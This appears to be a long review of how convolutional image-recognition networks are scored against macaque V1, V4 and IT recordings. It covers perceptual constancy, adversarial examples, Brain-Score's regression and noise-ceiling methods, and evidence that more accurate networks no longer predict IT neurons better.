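# Primate visual cortex as a test of humanlike vision in neural networks

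## Background: visual cortex, image-recognition networks and distal objects

The visual cortex is the part of the brain's outer layer that processes signals from the eyes. In monkeys and people, one chain of areas within it helps them recognize objects. For over a decade, neuroscientists have compared activity in that chain with the internal activity of artificial neural networks that label photographs. Some of these networks predict the responses of real neurons better than earlier models did. But such networks can also fail in ways that people do not. A change to a photograph too faint for anyone to notice can turn the answer from "cup" into something absurd. Some researchers have therefore built parts of the visual cortex into networks, partly in the hope of making them harder to fool. Whether this works is a separate question from whether a network that resembles visual cortex also represents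 the world as people do, though the two are easily confused.

### One cup, many images

A cup ten centimetres tall spans about 11 degrees of the visual field from half a metre away and about 3 degrees from two metres. At the greater distance, its image on the retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye, is roughly a quarter as tall, although the cup's own height hasn't changed.

Vision scientists and philosophers call the cup the distal object, meaning the thing in the world that causes the image and has its own size, shape and position. A proximal feature is a property of the image or of the light at the eye, such as the height of the cup's image, local contrast, or the ellipse that the cup's round rim projects when someone looks at it from an angle.

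One cup produces endlessly many images as distance, viewpoint, lighting and background change. Different objects can also produce images of the same height. For example, a 40 cm bucket two metres away casts an image as tall as that of a 10 cm cup half a metre away. Image height therefore cannot determine an object's size without other information, such as its distance.

People mostly manage this. Someone who watches the cup go across the room does not take it to be shrinking, and people's judgements of size are usually much closer to the real size than to the size of the image, although far things do tend to look a little smaller. Perceptual constancy is the capacity to register the same distal property while the proximal stimulus changes. The philosopher Tyler Burge writes of representing something "as the same despite significant variations in proximal stimulation" (quoted in a review of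 his *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). There are also constancies for colour, across changes in lighting, and for shape, across changes in viewing angle. On the traditional account, the visual system recovers the properties of the distal object from an ambiguous proximal stimulus. Buccella (2020), in *Perceptual constancy*, describes this account but defends a different one.

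Constancy requires more than recognition does. A system could identify a cup at both distances by ignoring image size, without carrying any information about how big the cup is. To register that the cup's size has stayed the same, it has to combine image size with other information.

### From V1 to IT

Primates rely on a series of brain areas called the ventral stream to recognize objects. Signals pass from the retina through a relay in the thalamus to V1, the primary visual cortex, then to V2, V4 and finally IT, the inferior temporal cortex. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, put the delay between successive areas at about 10 milliseconds. About 100 milliseconds after an image reaches the eye, activity that differs from image to image has spread through much of IT. Fibres also run from later areas back to earlier ones, and researchers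 disagree about how heavily recognition at a glance depends on them. DiCarlo and colleagues' working hypothesis is that it depends largely on signals passing forward.

A V1 neuron responds mostly to edges or gratings of a particular orientation within a small patch of the visual field, called its receptive field. It might fire when the left edge of the near cup falls on that patch. If the cup is moved back, the edge falls elsewhere, and the neuron stops firing or responds to whatever has replaced the edge.

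IT neurons have much larger receptive fields (DiCarlo and colleagues collect averages from 10 to about 25 degrees across) and respond to fairly complex combinations of features. Hardly any of them respond only to one kind of object, such as cups. A typical one responds strongly to about a tenth of the pictures in a large set, and those pictures often have nothing obvious in common. Many IT neurons do keep the same ranking of objects across moderate changes in position and size, so a neuron that fires more to the cup than to a shoe will tend to do so after both have moved or shrunk.

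The same review describes what the chain of areas does in geometrical terms. Each neuron in an area is one axis of a space, and each image is a point whose coordinates are the neurons' responses. All the images of the cup, at different distances and positions, form a curved surface. At the retina and in V1, the cup's surface and the shoe's are tangled together like two sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. In IT they are flatter and further apart, and a weighted sum of the responses of a few hundred neurons is enough to tell cup from shoe. All the information about the cup in IT was already present at the retina, but the chain of areas changes its format so that a simple readout can extract it.

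### What counts as a neuron's response

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. In most of this research, a neuron's response to an image means the number of spikes it fires within a short window after the image appears. For example, *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* counts spikes from 40 to 160 milliseconds after image onset in V1 and from 70 to 160 in V4, because V4 responds later. This drastically simplifies a neuron's activity to one number per image, but researchers can compare that number with those a network computes.

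The count varies between showings of the same image. The variation is close to Poisson, meaning the variance equals the mean, so a neuron that averages nine spikes to the cup typically fires about three more or fewer on any one showing. Thirty showings cut the uncertainty in the average to about half a spike. Experimenters therefore have to split limited recording time between showing many images and showing the same ones repeatedly.

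In *An extensive dataset of spiking activity to reveal the syntax*, Papale, Wang and colleagues (2025) released recordings from V1, V4 and IT for more than 25,000 natural images, which gives an idea of the current scale of such datasets. *A modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data* describes the set-up. Two macaques had a total of 15 Utah arrays, which are small grids of electrodes that stay in the cortex. The animals simply looked at the screen while each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of grey. Most pictures appeared once, but 100 appeared thirty times each, for testing.

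An electrode in such an array usually records several neighbouring cells at once, a signal called multi-unit activity. Isolating one cell gives a cleaner measurement, but in the two IT datasets compared in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, the implanted arrays let experimenters test about ten times as many images at each site. Arrays are also easier to implant in the rear and middle of IT than in its front end, the highest level of the hierarchy, so "IT data" can come from somewhat different parts of IT in different datasets.

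### Why macaques

Experimenters rarely have grounds to put electrodes into a healthy person's cortex. Macaques are a useful substitute because they recognize objects much as people do, and researchers have mapped their elaborate visual system in detail. Rajalingham, Schmidt and DiCarlo (2015), in *Comparison of Object Recognition Behavior in Human and Monkey*, found that macaques and people tend to mistake the same objects for each other. In the data used in *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques*, the correlation between macaque and human performance on individual images is about 0.77.

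Substituting macaques for humans has limits. The likely human counterpart of IT is a region around the lateral occipital cortex, but DiCarlo and colleagues say this correspondence is not well established. In *How good is the macaque monkey model of the human brain?*, Passingham (2009) notes that the two species' brains differ in the proportions of their regions and in the regions' fine structure. He recommends checking, wherever possible, that brain imaging gives the same result in both species before applying single-neuron findings from macaques to humans.

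Monkeys and humans also behave differently when categories depend on culture. *How monkeys carve up the visual world* (Wang, 2026) discusses experiments in which three macaques learned to sort pictures by a hidden rule. They extended "animate or inanimate" and "indoor or outdoor" to new pictures but failed with "Eastern or Western object", which people manage well. Across all the tasks, the monkeys' choices were closest to those of networks trained only on images, while human choices were closer to those of networks trained to match images with language. A network that resembles a macaque's visual cortex is therefore only indirectly humanlike, and probably less so the more a task depends on what people know beyond what they see.

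### Image-recognition networks

Most of these comparisons use convolutional neural networks, whose design is partly derived from biology. In the mid-twentieth century, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found two kinds of cell in the V1 of cats. Simple cells respond to a bar of a certain orientation at a certain place, while complex cells respond to the bar at several nearby places. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, traces how this work led to Kunihiko Fukushima's 1980 Neocognitron, which stacked layers of artificial simple and complex cells, and then to modern convolutional networks.

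A network of this type receives an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer holds filters, each a small grid of weights. The network slides each filter across the image. At every position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them, adds up the products, and sets the sum to zero if it is negative. The result is the activity of one unit, the network's rough equivalent of a neuron, and all the results from one filter form a feature map. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which makes the exact position of a feature matter less. The next layer does the same to the feature maps, and so on, so units in deeper layers depend on larger parts of the image and respond to more complex patterns. The last layer has one unit per category, and the network's answer is the category whose unit is most active.

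The weights start out random and become useful through training. ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, is a standard source of training images, and its best-known challenge uses over a million images in a thousand categories. For each photograph, a loss function measures how far the output is from the correct label. The backpropagation algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. The training procedure then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, without using any information about biological neurons.

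Engineers designed image-recognition networks to have stacked layers, local filters and growing receptive fields, so a resemblance to cortex in those respects is not a discovery. Lindsay argues that the useful evidence is the matches nobody engineered, such as a layer's activity predicting how an IT neuron responds to pictures not used to fit the prediction.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a network misclassify it, while people see no relevant change. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still treats vulnerability to such images as a general weakness of convolutional networks.

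Suppose that $x$ is a photograph of the cup, written as a list of pixel values, $y$ is the label "cup", $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L$ for its loss. The worst-case perturbation is the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most without exceeding a permitted size:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how the size of a perturbation is measured. Under $\ell_\infty$, a budget of 8 on pixel values from 0 to 255 allows every value to change by up to 8. Under $\ell_2$, the budget limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so a few pixels may change a lot if the others hardly change. Both measures only roughly approximate what people notice. For example, sliding the whole cup a few pixels to the left makes little visible difference but is an enormous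 change under either measure.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such small changes can have large effects because networks add up their inputs in a largely linear way. A colour image 224 pixels on a side contains about 150,000 numbers. If each number changes slightly in whichever direction increases a weighted sum, the effects add up. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, since its total effect grows only with the square root of the number of values. A network can therefore cope with visible graininess but fail on a change that is coordinated across the image and too small to see.

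An attacker with full knowledge of a network, including its weights, can easily find which way to change each pixel. Such a white-box attack uses the network's gradients, which give the effect of each pixel on the loss. The usual method takes a small step along the gradient, brings the image back within the allowed limit on changes if the step exceeded it, and repeats, often from several random starting points. An attacker without that access can craft examples on a different network, and these often work on the target network too.

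Adversarial robustness is accuracy on images altered in this way within a stated budget. The measured value depends on the attack as well as the network, because a weak attack may miss damaging perturbations and so overstate the network's robustness. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used the formula above as the basis for a defence called adversarial training. At each training step, an attack searches for damaging versions of the current images, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the network labels those versions correctly. The attack has to run again at each step because the weights have changed. This training protects the network against the kind of change that the attack searched for, but not necessarily against larger changes or changes limited by a different measure of size.

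A good network still answers "cup" when the cup moves across the room, even though the move changes a great many pixel values. It seems odd, then, that the network gives a different answer when an adversarial version of the image changes each value very slightly and leaves the pictured cup exactly as it was.

### Three senses of "humanlike"

A network's visual representation might be humanlike because its internal responses match those in the brain. When a cup appears, near or far, the pattern of activity in some layer of the network would correspond to the pattern in V1 or IT. One measure of this match is neural predictivity, a score for how well network activity predicts the activity of recorded neurons, usually in macaques.

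"Humanlike" can also describe a pattern of successes and errors. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this pattern, since two systems can each be right nine times in ten but fail on different pictures. Wang gives the example of a cat rendered with the skin of an elephant, which a network may label an elephant but a person still calls a cat. Finer comparisons examine which objects a system confuses with each other, or how difficult each image is for it. *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior* (Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues, 2018) compares difficulty image by image. Adversarial examples are also relevant to this sense of "humanlike" because they cause errors in networks that people do not make.

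In the most demanding sense of "humanlike", a network must represent the objects people see. When people see a cup of a certain size at a certain place, the network would represent the cup too, and not merely the contrasts and textures that tend to accompany the word "cup" in photographs. Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state represent a distal object, but they often look to constancy for an answer.

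None of these guarantees the others. Two systems can give the same answers through different internal processes. Responses that match on ordinary photographs may differ on altered ones. A network could also match a monkey's neural responses and errors on every picture in a test set while tracking image features rather than objects, if the features and objects always occur together in those pictures.

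The evidence divides in the same way. Recordings provide direct evidence about internal responses, while behavioural tests, including adversarial ones, provide direct evidence about successes and errors. Applying either kind of evidence to the question of objects requires a further argument. The most informative cases for that argument are those in which one object produces different images, such as a cup seen at two distances, or different objects produce images of the same height, such as a cup and a bucket.

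## How a network is scored against recordings from V1 and IT

To compute neural predictivity, the scorer uses some of the pictures a monkey saw to fit a formula that converts the network's activity into a neuron's response, then checks the formula's predictions on the remaining pictures. *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) turned this test into a public platform of the same name. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2019) uses almost the same method. Versions of the test differ in their details, some of which change the final score considerably.

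### The recordings

Najib Majaj and colleagues published the standard V4 and IT recordings in 2015. They implanted three electrode arrays in each of two macaques, one in V4 and two in IT, and recorded from a total of 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT. The animals viewed 2,560 greyscale pictures about 50 times each. Each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds, with a 100-millisecond gap between pictures. A site's response to a picture is its average firing rate from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the picture appears, relative to its response to a blank grey image.

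To make each picture, the experimenters took a three-dimensional computer model of one of 64 objects (eight each of animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables), chose its position, size and pose at random, and pasted it onto a natural background. A chair can end up tilted in mid-air. The backgrounds were also random, so that scenery such as water around a boat wouldn't help identify the object. As a result, an object's size in the picture is a poor guide to how far away it is supposed to be. The recordings can therefore show whether a neuron tolerates changes in image size, but they reveal little about whether it responds to the size of the object itself.

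The usual V1 recordings come from an experiment whose images contain no objects. Freeman and colleagues made them for a 2013 comparison of V1 and V2, recording the responses of 102 single neurons to 450 images. Each image spanned 4 degrees of the visual field and appeared 20 times for 100 milliseconds. The images are synthetic textures and patches of noise that share the textures' mix of orientations and scales but lack their structure. The absence of objects matters less for V1 than it would for IT, because a V1 neuron responds only to a small patch of a scene. Still, this set tests a network only on textures and noise, so extending its V1 score to photographs of objects is an assumption.

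Both sets have few images by current standards and many repeats. Papale and colleagues instead showed many images and repeated only the 100 test pictures. This provides far more varied data for fitting a formula, but only the repeated pictures show how noisy each site is. The accompanying data record, NIN's *TVSD* (2024), lists about 22,000 images, whereas the paper lists more than 25,000, which may include repeated showings. *STSBench* (2026) is another large dataset, but it covers the dorsal stream, a separate chain of visual areas that largely processes motion and location, so it is not directly relevant to scores for V1 or IT.

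### From network units to a neuron

The scorer next runs the same pictures through the network. A monkey sees a picture at a definite size, measured in degrees of the visual field, but a network receives only a grid of pixels. The scorer therefore has to choose how many degrees the grid represents, and a common choice is 8. This choice matters most for V1. Choosing 16 degrees instead would double the width of every filter in the network relative to the receptive fields it is supposed to match.

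A network also has many more layers than the ventral stream has areas. Schrimpf and colleagues tried a range of layers from each network and reported the best one for V4 and the best one for IT. Choosing the best layer on the same data used for scoring inflates the score slightly. Some V1 comparisons avoid this by choosing the layer on 135 of the 450 images and computing the score on the other 315. CORnet-S needs no search because Kubilius and colleagues, who built it, assigned its four blocks to V1, V2, V4 and IT in advance.

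No single unit in the chosen layer is the counterpart of a particular neuron, so the scorer looks for a weighted sum of units that behaves like the neuron:

$$y = Xw + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ lists the neuron's average response to each picture, $X$ has one row per picture and one column per unit, $w$ holds the weights, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the response that the weighted sum doesn't predict, including the neuron's noise.

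A layer usually has too many weights to fit directly. One with 256 feature maps of 14 by 14 positions has 50,176 units, but only 2,304 pictures (nine tenths of the 2,560) are available for the fit. Countless sets of weights would reproduce the training responses perfectly, and most of them would predict responses to new pictures badly. The standard method therefore reduces the number of weights in two steps. Principal component analysis first reduces the layer to the 1,000 combinations of units along which its activity varies most, as measured on 1,000 separate ImageNet photographs. Partial least squares regression (PLS) then finds the combination of these whose activity covaries most strongly with the neuron's response, removes what that combination accounts for, and repeats the process on the remainder until it has 25 combinations. The predicted response is a weighted sum of those 25. Replacing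 PLS with ridge regression can raise the same network's score on the same recordings by more than a tenth.

With the weights fixed, the formula predicts the neuron's response to the pictures left out of the fit. The scorer repeats the whole procedure ten times, leaving out a different tenth each time. For each neuron, the score is the Pearson correlation between the measured responses $y_i$ and the predicted responses $y'_i$ across the held-out pictures:

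$$r=\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)(y'_i-\bar y')}{\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2\,\sum_i (y'_i-\bar y')^2}}$$

A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the responses, even if every prediction is too high by the same amount. A correlation of 0 means the two have no linear relation. The score for a brain area is the median correlation over its neurons, averaged over the ten rounds. Schrimpf and colleagues chose the median because the values for individual neurons are not normally distributed.

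### Correcting for noise

No model can predict the random part of a neuron's response. Pospisil and Bair (2021) point out in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model* that variability from trial to trial biases the squared correlation, a common measure of fit, so a good model of a noisy neuron can look poor. Researchers therefore compare the score with a noise ceiling, which Chen and Bonner describe in *How to estimate noise ceilings for computational models of visual cortex* as the maximum predictive accuracy that any model could theoretically achieve.

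The usual estimate comes from the repeats. The scorer splits the showings of each picture into two halves, averages the neuron's response within each half, and correlates the two sets of averages across pictures. Call the result $r_{\text{half}}$. Each half contains only half the showings, so it is noisier than the full average, and the Spearman-Brown formula adjusts for that:

$$\rho = \frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1+r_{\text{half}}}$$

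The result, $\rho$, is the neuron's reliability, or the share of the variation in its average responses that comes from the pictures rather than noise.

Take an invented neuron in IT. The network's predictions correlate with its measured responses at $r = 0.56$. The two halves of its repeats correlate at 0.667, so its reliability is $1.333/1.667 = 0.80$. Dividing the correlation by the reliability gives 0.70. Squaring that gives 0.49, which is a figure for explained variance, the proportion of the neuron's variation that the network accounts for. A published score for this one neuron could take any of these forms:

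| Form of the score | Value for the invented neuron | Example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Raw correlation, $r$ | 0.56 | Schrimpf and colleagues in 2018; Kubilius and colleagues |
| Corrected correlation, $r/\rho$ | 0.70 | The general rule in Brain-Score's documentation |
| Corrected explained variance, $(r/\rho)^2$ | 0.49 | Sample output for Brain-Score's IT benchmark |
| Explained variance with a milder correction, $r^2/\rho$ | 0.39 | Textbook correction for a noise-free model |

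The two early papers report raw correlations, and the 2018 one lists the ceilings separately, 0.892 for V4 and 0.817 for IT. Later V1 comparisons generally report explained variance corrected for reliability. Brain-Score's *Benchmarks* documentation describes dividing the raw score by the ceiling, so a raw score of 0.8 with a ceiling of 0.8 becomes 1. But Brain-Score's software page gives an IT example with a raw value of 0.225, a ceiling of 0.816 and a final score of 0.076. That final score is the raw value divided by the ceiling, then squared, which makes it explained variance. IT scores from 2018 therefore have to be converted before they can be compared with later ones. DenseNet-169's 2018 score of 0.606, for example, becomes roughly 0.55 on the newer scale.

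The last row of the table needs explaining. If a model output the neuron's true average response to every picture, its correlation with the measured averages would be $\sqrt{\rho}$, or about 0.89 in the example, where $\rho$ is 0.80. The right divisor for a noise-free model is therefore $\sqrt{\rho}$. Schrimpf and colleagues give a formula of this kind for behaviour. They divide by the square root of the product of the two systems' reliabilities, and set the network's reliability to 1 because it gives the same answer every time. Dividing by $\rho$ is equivalent to assuming that the network's predictions are only as reliable as the neuron's responses, and it gives a higher score.

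The ceiling may be too high in another respect. It reflects how consistently a neuron responds to the same image, but neurons differ between healthy monkeys, and Schrimpf and colleagues concede that it may be unreasonable to expect one model to predict every monkey's. Recordings from two animals are not enough to estimate how much lower the ceiling should be. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a network should pass if it differs from a brain no more than one brain differs from another. That seems the better standard for claims about primates in general, although it requires recordings from more animals than most laboratories have.

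### Representational similarity analysis

The main alternative to regression is representational similarity analysis, which involves no fitting. The researcher calculates how different the activity patterns are for every pair of pictures, once for a layer of the network and once for the recorded neurons. The score is the correlation between the two lists of differences, each of which has about 3.3 million entries for 2,560 pictures. If IT responds similarly to a near cup and a far cup but differently to a shoe, a network that does the same scores well. Every unit normally counts equally, whereas regression can give useless units a weight of zero. A network in which a small minority of units carries the information found in IT may therefore do well under regression and badly under similarity analysis. Schrimpf and colleagues prefer regression because it makes a specific prediction about each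 neuron's firing rate. However, regression is also more flexible, so part of the match may come from the fitted weights and not from the network.

### Brain-Score as its authors presented it

The first version of Brain-Score combined neural predictivity for V4, neural predictivity for IT, and a score for behaviour. V1 was added later. For the behavioural part, 1,472 people recruited online saw a picture for 100 milliseconds and then chose which of two objects it contained. The analysis uses 240 pictures of 24 kinds of object. To get comparable choices from a network, the scorer trains a simple readout on other pictures. The readout converts activity in the layer before the output into a probability for each object. If it gives "dog" 0.6 and "bear" 0.2, the network counts as choosing the dog over the bear three times in four.

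The scorer then converts both sets of choices into $d'$, which measures how well an observer tells two things apart, discounting any general habit of answering "dog". It subtracts the average for each pair of objects, so that a network gets no credit merely for finding dogs harder to tell from bears than from zebras, as people do. The remaining values show how hard each individual picture is, and the score is the correlation between the human and network values. A network that never made a mistake would not get a perfect score, because people do make mistakes.

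The overall Brain-Score was the average of the three scores. For DenseNet-169, the top network in 2018, these were 0.663, 0.606 and 0.378, which average 0.549. Schrimpf and colleagues acknowledge that averaging without rescaling may penalize scores that vary little. Across the 25 networks they list, the behavioural score ranges from 0.180 to 0.389, but the IT score ranges only from 0.542 to 0.606. A network's rank therefore depended more on its agreement with people's errors than with monkeys' neurons.

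The Brain-Score paper claimed that DenseNet-169, CORnet-S and ResNet-101 were the most brain-like of the networks tested, and that no network captured all the predictable variation in the data. The scores do not test the paper's starting premise that the networks functionally most similar to the brain will contain the mechanisms most like the brain's.

Brain-Score's developers described the platform as a benchmark for the brain sciences and did not claim that a higher score would automatically yield better models for machine learning. They cautioned that the score can show that one model is better than another but not why. They called the set of tests far from complete and listed distorted images among the material still to add. They also doubted that one network should ultimately fit both macaques and humans, although the first Brain-Score averaged a model's match to monkey neurons with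 its match to human choices.

### The platform since then

In *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020) require any model they score to accept images as input, consist of neuron-like parts that its makers assign to brain areas, and attempt the same tasks as the animals or people it is compared with. They give every benchmark equal weight because any other weighting seemed arbitrary at the time.

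A public ranking creates a risk that people will adjust their networks to fit these particular neurons and pictures. Proposed safeguards include limiting how often anyone can obtain a score and steadily adding new benchmarks. The platform also scores models on some data that it keeps private. Kubilius and colleagues had already checked for this problem more directly with 288 neurons from two new monkeys, first using 640 of the old pictures and then 1,600 photographs. During the test with photographs, the electrodes were apparently wearing out, and the team kept only the 86 neurons with a reliability of at least 0.9.

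By 2026, Brain-Score had grown from three benchmarks to dozens of datasets. It now covers language as well as vision, according to MIT Quest, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology research programme that develops it with the Swiss university EPFL. BERG, a software library for generating predicted brain responses, offers hundreds of Brain-Score's vision models. The vision results form a table with one row per model, and *How aligned are different alignment metrics? (2024)* sorts the columns into neural, behavioural and engineering benchmarks. The organizers ran a competition for better models in 2022, and Brain-Score (2024) announced another with prizes for benchmarks on which the leading models fail.

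The leaderboard still ranks models by their average score across benchmarks because, according to Brain-Score's *Integrative Benchmarks*, the best model of a domain should explain all the neural and behavioural data. But EPFL's *New preprint* (2025) reports that larger scale improves networks' match to behaviour while their match to neurons levels off, so a model can rise in the ranking without predicting neurons any better. Small differences in rank may also mean nothing, because *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) finds many distinct models equivalent in brain alignment. For studying V1 or IT, the scores for separate areas are more useful than the overall rank.

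*BBScore* (Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari, 2026) presents a Stanford framework, separate from Brain-Score, with more than 60 network designs for images, video and language. Some researchers who use Brain-Score are looking for tests that go further than its scores. In an August 2026 study listed by MIT Quest, Iván Felipe Rodríguez and colleagues propose tolerance to changes in scale as a test of ventral-stream models, which is close to the case of one cup at two distances.

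## Whether networks that predict neurons better are more accurate and more robust

Researchers can score dozens or hundreds of existing networks on neural predictivity and check what correlates with a high score. They have mostly looked at accuracy at labeling ordinary photographs and robustness to adversarial changes. In 2014, more accurate networks clearly predicted IT better, but this no longer holds among the most accurate networks. More robust networks seem to predict V1 better. The evidence that they also predict IT better is mixed, and the surveys differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why.

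### Accuracy and IT prediction in 2014

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, built almost 6,000 small convolutional networks. Each had one to three layers and 57 adjustable settings, such as the size of its receptive fields and the threshold at which a unit becomes active. Their filter weights were random. The team showed every network 5,760 pictures of objects on unrelated backgrounds, using the same eight object categories as the standard IT recordings. They trained a linear classifier on each network's output units to measure how well the network could sort the pictures, and used linear regression to measure how well it predicted responses at 168 sites in IT.

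Among the 2,016 networks with randomly chosen settings, categorization accuracy and IT prediction correlated at 0.55. The team then searched for settings that improved categorization, without using any neural data. Across the 2,043 networks from this search, the correlation was 0.78, and the best of them predicted IT as well as the best networks from a separate search for settings that improved IT prediction. The networks tuned to predict IT did not categorize as well as those tuned for categorization. No single setting correlated with IT prediction nearly as strongly as categorization accuracy did.

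These networks were all fairly bad at the task, with balanced accuracy reaching only about 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. Yamins and colleagues therefore built a larger, four-layer network that matched people on a range of recognition tasks. Across this network, its predecessors and several older models of vision, accuracy and prediction of IT correlated at 0.87. The researchers also plotted an imaginary observer that knows each object's category and nothing else about the picture. It predicted IT much less well than the trend would suggest, so perfect accuracy is not enough to predict IT well. The correlation holds among layered networks that work from pixels, where the features that help with categories apparently also help with predicting neurons.

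### The reversal at high accuracy

Later networks were far more accurate, and the relation weakened. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) point out in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* that the Brain-Score team had already noticed a weaker relation among the best networks, although the overall correlation between ImageNet accuracy and IT prediction was 0.92. Linsley and colleagues examined 104 networks on the Brain-Score website and found that the more accurate recent ones predicted IT worse on all three IT datasets they checked.

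To learn more about the cause, they used recordings that Michael Arcaro and colleagues had published in 2020, which cover fewer pictures but in more spatial detail. A monkey kept its eyes on a dot while the same photograph appeared repeatedly, for 200 milliseconds at a time. The photograph's position changed with each showing, so a neuron's receptive field landed on a different part of it. The combined responses form a map of which parts of the photograph make the neuron fire.

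The scoring follows the usual Brain-Score method with small changes. It divides a layer's feature map into patches that correspond to the recorded positions, fits a partial least squares (PLS) regression, and predicts the neuron's response to each patch of a photograph left out of the fit. The network's score is the rank correlation between predicted and recorded responses for its best layer, divided by a noise ceiling.

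Linsley and colleagues scored 135 networks this way. Of these, 62 were convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet, and 25 were vision transformers, which exchange information between all patches of an image instead of sliding local filters across it. Another 23 were trained on additional pictures, 10 were trained without labels, and 15 were trained to resist noise or adversarial examples. IT prediction again got worse as ImageNet accuracy rose. But the two networks the paper gives as an example predict IT equally well, although ResNetv2-152x4 labels 84.9% of ImageNet pictures correctly and ConvNeXt-tiny 74.3%.

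The maps hint at the cause. The IT sites responded to faces, other objects, and things that usually accompany faces, whereas the best-fitting units of highly accurate networks often responded strongly to the background.

The paper relies heavily on a Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and IT prediction. This part of the evidence is weaker than it looks, because such a front slopes downward by definition. If one network on it is more accurate than another, it must also be worse at predicting IT, or the other network would not be on the front. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how steeply the front falls, and on whether IT prediction also falls as accuracy rises among the networks behind it.

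The recordings also have limits. They come from 95 neurons in two monkeys, each of which saw its own set of only 14 photographs. All the electrodes sat in face patches, the parts of IT that respond more to faces than to other things, while ImageNet has no category for faces or people. No photograph appeared repeatedly at the same position, so the team could not set a neuron's noise ceiling by comparing the neuron with itself, and used its highest correlation with any other recorded neuron instead. This may distort the absolute scores, but it should hardly change the order of the networks, because the scorer divides every network's results by the same ceilings.

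The small number of photographs seems the more serious problem. The best reply is that the same trend appears in the Brain-Score datasets, which don't target face patches. The two kinds of picture are also very different. A simple classifier could tell Brain-Score's standard IT pictures from ImageNet photographs 98.7% of the time, but it could tell the 28 photographs from them only 56.5% of the time, which is close to guessing. The reversal is therefore unlikely to appear only because the test pictures look unlike the training pictures.

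### The neural harmonizer

Linsley and colleagues suspected that the training was at fault and not the design of the networks. They tested this with the neural harmonizer, a training method that pushes a network to base its answer on the parts of a photograph that people consider important. The human data come from ClickMe, an online game whose players mark the parts of a picture that matter for recognizing the object. About 200,000 ImageNet photographs have such a map. For these, the training procedure minimizes

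$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}+\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|\,z\big(P_i(g(x))\big)^{+}-z\big(P_i(\phi)\big)^{+}\right\|^2+\lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ is the ordinary loss for wrong labels. $g(x)$ is the network's importance map, computed from its gradients, which measure how much each pixel of the photograph $x$ affects the answer, and $\phi$ is the human map. $P_i$ reduces a map to the $i$-th of several levels of coarseness, so the two maps have to agree in both outline and detail. The function $z$ puts both maps on the same scale, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. The last term keeps the network's weights small, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the two added terms count.

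The team trained six networks of different designs this way. The harmonized networks predicted neurons significantly better than the best of the 135 others, both in the two areas recorded in one monkey and in the single area recorded in the other. Their training used no neural data, so human judgements about pictures improved the prediction of monkey neurons. The harmonized networks still account for only 50 to 60% of the variance in the neurons' activity.

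The paper says the harmonizer breaks the trade-off between accuracy and IT prediction, and the six harmonized networks do predict IT better than all the others at their level of accuracy. But their ImageNet accuracies range from 69.3% to 78.6%, well below those of the most accurate networks, and harmonizing networks trained on larger collections would require human maps for more pictures. The gain may also be partly specific to face patches. In one harmonized network the team examined, predictions depended mostly on parts of faces, heads and arms, while those of the ordinary version depended more on backgrounds and edges. Relying on such body parts should especially help a network predict neurons that prefer faces.

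### Decline or plateau

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, put the turning point on Brain-Score's standard IT recordings at about 70% ImageNet accuracy, where networks explain roughly half of the neural variance. They then tested hundreds of networks from a public library on the spatially mapped recordings. On a version of ImageNet that accepts several labels per photograph, 111 of these networks were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, was no better aligned with IT than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

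Below the turning point, networks with higher accuracy and more training data matched IT better. Above it, the team could not explain the differences between networks by the number of layers, the number of weights, the type of architecture, the training data or anything else the team checked. According to the abstract, alignment plateaus and in some cases worsens, a more careful claim than the title of the 2023 paper. This survey is larger but uses the same mapped recordings as before, so it does not independently confirm the earlier result.

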